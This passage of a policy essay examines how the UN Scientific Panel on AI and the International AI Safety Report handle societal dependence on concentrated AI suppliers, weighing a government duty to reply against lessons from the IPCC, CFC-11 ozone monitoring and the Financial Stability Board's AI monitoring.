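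The Panel is relatively independent of governments. Developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to give it administrative guidance, and more say in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any such influence. This independence protects findings that a powerful government dislikes. The drawback is that governments, which help choose the UN climate panel's questions, had no part in choosing this Panel's, so none has committed itself to taking the answers seriously.

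Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay equally independent of the technology industry, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Their presence makes the finding on concentration harder to dismiss as hostile to business. It also leaves readers wondering whether the Panel would have stated the finding more strongly without them.

The Panel's consensus process may also weaken its warnings. Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence, and called the published report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That rule is sensible for a scientific report, but researchers have barely studied what happens when many services lose the same AI model at once. The Panel might therefore have too little evidence to include a warning about this, even if its members were worried.

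The argument against non-prescriptive reports is that a warning addressed to everyone is easy to ignore. Each government can wait for the others to act, and each company can point out that it has not been asked to do anything. McNeil criticises the Panel for identifying concentration without recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power, data and models. The Panel's mandate rules out such recommendations, but the Panel could have said more within it. For example, it wrote that the proposed Global Fund "may help" countries develop AI, and it could also have written that backup suppliers may help hospitals.

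### Whether the Panel hides the companies

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this erasure starts with the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and being "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design, but the Panel left it out again, describing AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio fears that governments will copy a definition that omits the people who build AI, and write policies that hold nobody responsible.

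The criticism of the wording is fair, but the rest of the report does discuss the companies' role. In its passage on concentration, the Panel names ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA and says that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Elsewhere it notes that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that the owners of chips, cloud services and models can collect rents even from firms outside the AI industry. A law could adopt the Panel's definition and identify the responsible companies in a separate clause.

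Salvaggio's charge fits one detail of the passage on concentration better than it fits the whole. The passage names three companies, all in the chip business. For cloud computing and access to models, where a failure would reach hospitals soonest, it mentions the three largest providers without naming them. A health minister who wanted to ask those providers about their backups would have to look up their names elsewhere.

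### Who has acted on the assessments

There seems to be no public case of a government or regulator changing a rule because of the Safety Report's findings on dependence. The clearest documented use is by the UN Panel, which cites the 2026 edition on AI progress and on how far safety depends on developers' goodwill. Informing another assessment is useful, but it doesn't provide backups for hospitals that depend on AI.

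The lack of a public case doesn't prove that the report had no influence. Officials may read it, change their minds and never mention it in the resulting law. Neither body requires governments to record what they did with a finding, so it would be hard to tell whether officials ignored a report or acted on it without saying so.

Some governments are already trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool computing resources and expertise. It cites the EU's AI Continent Action Plan and a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. There is no evidence that either assessment prompted these plans. Pooling could also make a shared data centre a single point of failure for every country that used it.

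### What a duty to reply could look like

A government can promise to answer a warning without promising to follow anyone's advice. Suppose a health ministry announces in advance that if one failure could stop triage at more than 45 of its 100 hospitals, it will publish a reply within 90 days. The reply must explain what the ministry will do, or why it will do nothing.

Four firms supply triage systems to 40, 30, 20 and 10 of the hospitals, each from its own data centre. The failure of one data centre could stop triage at no more than 40 hospitals, which is too few to require a reply from the ministry. Then the second and third firms move into the same data centre. A fire there could stop triage at 50 hospitals, so the ministry now has to reply, although no firm's market share has changed.

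The ministry might pay for backups at ten of the 50 hospitals, which would bring the number down to 40. It might keep extra nurses on call, or conclude that fires are too rare to justify the cost. The scientists would remain non-prescriptive because they would supply only the number, and the ministry would be free to disagree with its critics. Choosing 45 as the limit would be a political decision, so the ministry, not the scientists, should make it.

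Ministries could write empty replies, and suppliers could arrange their business to stay just below the limit. Still, doctors and journalists could compare one year's reply with the next year's figures, which they cannot do when a government does not reply.

The Panel's finding on concentration would need figures for individual countries and services before anyone could answer it in this way. A health minister can do little about one company's 80% share of the world market for AI chips, but can answer for the number of hospitals in the country that would stop working if a particular supplier failed.

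In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, groups at the Dialogue call for mandatory assessments of AI's effects on the environment and human rights, with internationally comparable measurements and public disclosure. Governments could add dependence on AI to those assessments, although disclosure alone would not oblige anyone to respond to the findings.

### The proposals of November 2026

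Three proposals made in November 2026 could lead to new international commitments on AI. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

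None of the three, as described so far, would oblige anyone to respond to a finding on dependence.

| Proposal | Closest provision | What a duty to reply would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Alerts about dependence before anything fails, and a deadline for answering them |
| Guterres's global framework | Independent oversight | A text that covers dependence and names who must answer |
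| Manchester Compact | Disclosure of risks and incidents | A definition of risk that includes shared suppliers, and a duty to answer what companies disclose |

The Paris Call is the most concrete arrangement, because companies have signed it and its alerts have a sender and recipients. If a signatory's model failed and hospitals had to stop triage, an alert could warn others who relied on the same data centre. But the alerts cover incidents, not society's dependence on AI. The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

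Guterres's framework could go furthest, mainly because governments have not written it yet. His deadline is November 2027, during the General Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact, so governments could write a duty to reply into the framework and ask the Panel for the necessary figures at the same session. They would first have to agree that dependence is one of the risks the framework covers.

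*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the British plan for a compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. If "risks" included a data centre shared by competing AI companies, disclosure could provide some of the information needed to map dependencies. The G20 also includes the United States and China, though that will make the text harder to agree on.

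Britain could require its own ministers to reply to such findings without waiting for the G20. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

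## Combining assessment with continuous observation: climate, ozone and finance

People who want a global scientific body for AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC assesses climate research for governments and relies on other organisations to measure the climate continuously with weather stations, ocean floats and satellites. The UN Panel and the Safety Report assess research on AI in a similar way, but hardly anyone continuously measures dependence on AI. Financial regulators have come closest, yet in 2025 none of those who answered an international survey collected data on AI more than once a year.

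### How the IPCC works

Governments start an IPCC report by agreeing on its outline. Volunteer scientists in three working groups then assess the published research on the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways of limiting it. Experts and governments comment on the drafts. Finally, representatives of 195 governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on the wording.

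According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the whole process typically takes five to seven years. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later, but the process is slow, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic in order to reach a political compromise.

Scientists keep measuring the climate whether or not an IPCC report is due. They have measured carbon dioxide in the air at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii since 1958, when the concentration was about 315 parts per million. By 2024 it averaged about 425. Governments can't negotiate that number, although they can argue about how to describe it. Nearly 4,000 robotic floats also drift through the oceans, each diving to about 2,000 metres every ten days or so to record temperature and salinity.

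Even so, the figures in an IPCC report go out of date. The last full set of reports came out between 2021 and 2023, and the IPCC plans to finish the next set in 2029. In June 2023 the climate scientist Piers Forster and colleagues began publishing a yearly paper, *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, to update the IPCC's main figures between reports. They use the newest observations, stay close to the IPCC's methods and publish their data.

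| | IPCC report of 2021 | Indicators, June 2023 | Indicators, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming caused by people, ten-year average | 1.07°C (2010–2019) | 1.14°C (2013–2022) | 1.22°C (2015–2024) |
| Carbon dioxide people can still emit with an even chance of staying below 1.5°C | 500 billion tonnes from 2020 | 250 billion tonnes from 2023 | 130 billion tonnes from 2025 |

The second row shows why such a series needs careful explanation. The remaining budget halved in three years, a drop of 250 billion tonnes. Emissions of about 40 billion tonnes a year account for only 120 billion of that, and revised estimates account for the rest. Someone who saw only the two totals would think emissions had been twice as high as they were.

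The yearly papers don't go through government approval, so they carry less political weight than IPCC reports but can come out six months after the data end. Nobody could yet write a similar paper about dependence on AI, because there is no earlier figure to recalculate and no network collecting new data.

### How scientists caught a banned gas

The ozone layer is a closer test of what monitoring adds to assessment, because measurements revealed something that official reports had missed. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. CFC-11 production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The treaty also requires a scientific assessment at least every four years.

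In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found strong evidence that somebody was making CFC-11 again. Its concentration at remote measuring stations fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

A rough calculation shows how scientists can estimate emissions from changes in concentration. The air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, which lasts about 57.5 years on average, so natural processes removed about 4 parts per trillion a year (230 / 57.5). One part per trillion worldwide weighs roughly 23 gigagrams, or 23,000 tonnes. The concentration would therefore fall by 1.7 parts per trillion a year if emissions of 54 gigagrams added back 2.3, but by only 1.1 if emissions of 67 gigagrams added back 2.9.

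The full model gave emission rates of 54 gigagrams a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13 plus or minus 5 gigagrams a year.

Changes in air circulation could also slow the decline of CFC-11, because sunlight destroys the gas high in the atmosphere. In simulations, such changes accounted for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that growth.

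Old foam was another possible source, since it still held a large amount of CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues considered this explanation improbable, because the share leaking out each year would have had to double in 15 years to match the measurements. They also found a clue at Mauna Loa, where winds each autumn bring pollution from eastern Asia, including a refrigerant called HCFC-22. CFC-11 rose and fell along with HCFC-22 there only after 2012.

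An outside scientist quoted by the Associated Press (2018) called this "rogue production". EFCTC, a trade body for European makers of similar chemicals, said that the extra emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the emissions had slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%. The two figures are compatible because the emissions were small compared with the total chlorine already there but large compared with its yearly decline.

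Locating the source required stations much closer to it. In 2019 Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are often downwind of China. They traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They couldn't locate the rest, partly because much of the world has no station near enough.

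The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile asked Chinese foam makers which chemicals they were using, and several admitted to using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 annual global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18 gigagrams, to roughly their level before the rise.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| After 2012 | Emissions of CFC-11 rise |
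| 2014 | A scheduled assessment projects a faster decline than the stations go on to measure |
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues report the rise |
| July 2018 | Campaigners publish evidence from foam makers |
| November 2018 | The next scheduled assessment includes the finding |
| May 2019 | Scientists trace much of the rise to two Chinese provinces |
| 2019 | Emissions return to about their earlier level |
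| February 2021 | Scientists publish evidence of the drop |

The first paper on the rise, based on the stations' measurements, appeared more than five years after the rise began and only six months before the assessment. But without the stations, the 2018 assessment could have reported only the production that countries declared, which was almost none.

The assessments also projected how fast CFC-11 should decline. A decline of 1.0 parts per trillion a year was alarming only because scientists expected 2 or more. Monitoring of dependence on AI would need similar projections, and the UN Panel or the Safety Report could produce them well.

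### What financial regulators measure

Finance has the nearest thing to an observing network for dependence on AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and regions, though its decisions don't bind them. While chairing the G20, South Africa asked the FSB for a report on monitoring AI. For the resulting report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), 28 authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation described their monitoring.

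A large majority collected some data on the use of AI. The FSB then suggested indicators of dependence on outside suppliers. Most of these indicators go well beyond current practice.

| What a regulator needs to know | Suggested indicators | What authorities did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside? | Share of AI applications that outside suppliers provide; share that run outside the firm's own premises | Many asked about this in surveys |
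| Which services are critical? | Registers of critical AI services and their suppliers | A few asked, mostly relying on firms' own judgement |
| How much rests on one supplier? | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier, or on closely connected ones | Several looked at which suppliers firms used most |
| How hard is it to switch? | Cost and time of switching; number of competing suppliers | Little sign that anyone studied this in depth |

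This list is better suited to measuring dependence than any of the usage figures that AI developers and statistical offices publish, because it includes how critical a service is and how long it would take to replace. The phrase "closely connected" could also cover rival AI companies that share a data centre. The list lacks a measure of how much work staff could do by hand while they waited for a replacement.

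The Financial Stability Board considers British surveys among the best public sources. Outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses in British financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their main suppliers of AI models, the top three accounted for 44% of the answers, up from 18%. Part of that increase may reflect a change in what firms meant by AI, because regulators published the earlier survey a month before ChatGPT was released.

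Firms rated only about 16% of the uses supplied from outside as highly material, so roughly one in twenty of all uses (0.33 × 0.16) was both highly material and dependent on an outside supplier. That low share offers limited reassurance, because it counts a bank's fraud checks and its meeting summaries as one use each. The firms also rated the uses themselves, and a firm may not know how important a service is until it stops.

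### The gaps in finance

Definitions differ even among respondents to the same survey. The FSB says that some firms report an AI model they bought and slightly adapted as an outside model, while others report it as their own. If 20 banks all adapted the same purchased model but only ten reported it as an outside model, the survey would show that half of the banks depend on an outside supplier when all of them do.

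Regulators also know little about suppliers further back in the chain. A bank has a contract with its software vendor, but probably not with the company that made the vendor's model or with the owner of the data centre. Surveys generally don't include the AI companies. If a bank uses free software, it may have no contract with anyone and nobody to call when the software fails.

The authorities collected their data infrequently for bodies that watch markets by the second. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none did so more often. Most of the surveys and reporting schemes were voluntary, and only just over half of the supervisors with data published any totals.

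The FSB found no indicator in use anywhere that directly measures the risk that firms using similar AI will all buy or sell at once. It does cite a promising method from a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices differed during outages.

This method is appealing because it needs no one's permission. If trading changes whenever ChatGPT goes down, some investors were relying on it, whatever they would have said in a survey. An outage can reveal hidden reliance, much as measurements of air over Hawaii revealed hidden production. But the method works only where somebody already records activity minute by minute, and it can't show how investors would cope with a week-long outage.

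### What the FSB did in 2026

On 31 August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared technology (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Three days later, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within hours of one another. Bailey was mainly worried about cyberattacks and did not predict the outages, but a bank that had followed his advice would have been better prepared for them.

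Most of the year's other work was guidance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted in June on a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) and published 12 final practices on 15 October, including one on outside suppliers. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary of the draft, this practice covered supply chains, concentration and business continuity, and the FSB did not intend the set as an international standard. A bank could follow such guidance fully without learning how many other banks had chosen the same model.

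The FSB may return to measurement. At a meeting in Basel in November, it stressed the need to keep monitoring AI and made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026). Members also discussed whether to update the FSB's earlier publications on AI. However, much of the concern was about the debt that companies have taken on to build AI. That debt could go bad if revenues disappoint, which would threaten the banks that lent the money, even those that don't use AI.

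### The case for and against an IPCC for AI

Supporters of an IPCC for AI want a description of the problem that rival governments accept, as the IPCC has provided for climate policy. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment after a workshop in July 2024, thought the process of reaching agreement was also valuable in itself, because the officials who take part go on to work on AI policy elsewhere.

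They doubted that one body could do everything people wanted from it. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work. Insisting on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies. A report only on the dangers of advanced AI can be produced quickly, but it will frustrate countries that mainly fear missing the benefits.

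Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years and involve governments closely, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI every year, under a separate organisation such as the OECD. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, called this the beginnings of a solution.

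The UN Panel that governments created works quickly and without government approval, so it resembles the independent yearly report more than the slow process that the Carnegie paper recommended for the UN. The Panel and the Safety Report both provide fast reviews by scientists, and there is no review that governments approve. The Safety Report still relies on the British arrangement, which the paper wanted to keep only until something permanent replaced it.

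The paper warned that a purely scientific UN body might lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The American vote against the Panel's members seems to confirm this, but involving governments does not guarantee their support either. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was also leaving the IPCC, which does involve governments.

Tony Oweke's 2026 article for CFR considers the same choice after it had been made. Oweke points out that the IPCC's long cycle allows for extensive review, and that the UN Panel's thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. Approval at the IPCC has also become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI panel that copied the IPCC's approval procedure could face the same problem from the start, because the countries approving a finding on dominant suppliers would include those where the suppliers are based.

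*Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) calls for an international body that does its own research, which Frazier thought would have the best chance of detecting AI's risks. Such a body would differ substantially from the IPCC, which only reviews what others have found.

Most of this debate concerns who should write and approve the reports. Pouget and colleagues observe that nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what AI systems can do and how they affect people, but none of the six ideas in their summary is a network to collect it. Without such a network, a body for AI could copy every rule of the IPCC and still lack most of what makes the IPCC's reports possible.

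### Where the comparison breaks down

The owner of a secret CFC-11 plant can't stop the gas from reaching Hawaii, where it can be measured. The evidence of dependence on AI, by contrast, is in contracts, customer lists and staff rosters, which their owners can refuse to share. This is the most serious difference, but the law can narrow it. Bank supervisors can require the firms they oversee to answer questions, and some already do so about AI. Nobody has comparable powers over hospitals, banks and ambulance services together.

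CFC-11 also mixes through the atmosphere, so a small number of remote stations can represent the whole world. Dependence on AI can differ between countries and between sectors in the same city, so a survey of banks in London is a poor guide to clinics in Nairobi, or even to clinics in London. A monitor of dependence would therefore need far more observation points for the same coverage.

AI also changes faster than the atmosphere. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by less than 1% a year, and a method from the 1990s can still measure it. An indicator that counted the users of a particular AI model might be useless within a year or two. One solution is to define the indicator by the service rather than the technology. For example, "the share of payments that banks could check for fraud if their main AI supplier stopped" would mean the same thing after several generations of models.

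Dependence on AI has no agreed unit comparable to parts per million, and it isn't obvious how to count a hospital that can't do triage and a bank that can't check for fraud on the same scale. But global average temperature can't be measured directly either. Scientists had to agree on how to combine thousands of readings, how to fill the gaps between them and which period to compare them with. Economists similarly had to agree on how to combine the prices of things as different as bread and haircuts to measure inflation.

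So a unit is partly a matter of agreement, which someone has to bring about. A modest start would be to report the worst single failure separately for hospitals and for banks. Ten such figures for ten services would be less elegant than one global number, but more useful to a minister.

The treaty also helped the ozone scientists. It permitted practically no new CFC-11, so evidence of new production was evidence that someone had broken the rules. No treaty limits how many banks may depend on one AI model, so even if a monitor could find that the number had doubled, governments would still have to decide whether the increase was acceptable.

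### Three ways to organise it

Suppose the share of a country's banks using the same AI model to check payments for fraud rises from 10% to 40% during 2027. The model works well, and no researcher happens to study it.

An assessment body working alone would probably not notice the change until the first long outage. The UN Panel and the Safety Report are in roughly this position on shared suppliers today.

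A banking supervisor that updated a register of critical AI services every quarter would see the rise within months and could question the banks at once. The assessment body would still be useful, because it could explain what had happened in other countries at 40%, whether the model's rivals shared its weaknesses, and whether the same thing was happening in insurance. Ozone monitoring works this way, with stations that detect a change and scientists who assess what it means.

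Relying on separate monitors leaves gaps, because they cover only what their owners choose to cover. Scientists couldn't locate part of the CFC-11 increase because nobody had put a station in the right place. Monitors can also close. In 2025 the US government proposed a budget that would have ended funding for the Mauna Loa Observatory, which has the longest continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air.

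An assessment body could avoid both problems by running its own indicators. The FSB does this in finance. For more than a decade, it has published a yearly report on investment funds and other lenders that aren't banks, using data its members supply. It can do so because its members are public authorities, many of which already collect such data from the firms they oversee. The UN Panel's members, by contrast, are 40 individuals with other jobs.

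The Panel would also need a wider mandate, since the present one limits it to existing research. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes the negotiations over that mandate as arduous, and governments may not want to reopen them. There is also a scientific objection to the Panel running its own surveys. If one showed dependence falling and an outside study showed it rising, the Panel would have to judge between them with its reputation tied to its own result.

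| | Assessment alone | Assessment fed by separate monitors | Assessment body with its own indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing example | UN Panel and Safety Report on shared suppliers | IPCC; ozone assessments | FSB on lenders that aren't banks |
| When it would notice the change at the banks | After a study or an outage | Within months, if a supervisor keeps a register | After the next round of its survey |
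| Main weakness | Misses what nobody publishes | Gaps in coverage; definitions that don't match | High cost; has to judge its own data |
| What the UN Panel would need | Nothing new | Data from national authorities | A wider mandate, money and staff |

Separate monitors look like the best choice for AI, mainly because national regulators, not scientists, have the power to demand data. Reconciling their definitions would still take work. Forster's group shows one way to do this without a new institution. A few researchers could collect the regulators' figures each year, recalculate them by one method and publish the result. The UN Panel could then assess it as existing research.

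Finance is the obvious place to begin. FSB members have already suggested limiting surveys to a few high-value questions, and one authority said its voluntary survey got a very high response because the questions were simple. Two questions might be enough at first: which AI model supports your most critical service, and how many days would you need to replace it? The FSB will publish its 2027 work plan early in the new year, so its members could agree to ask both questions before the UN Panel's next annual report in the spring.
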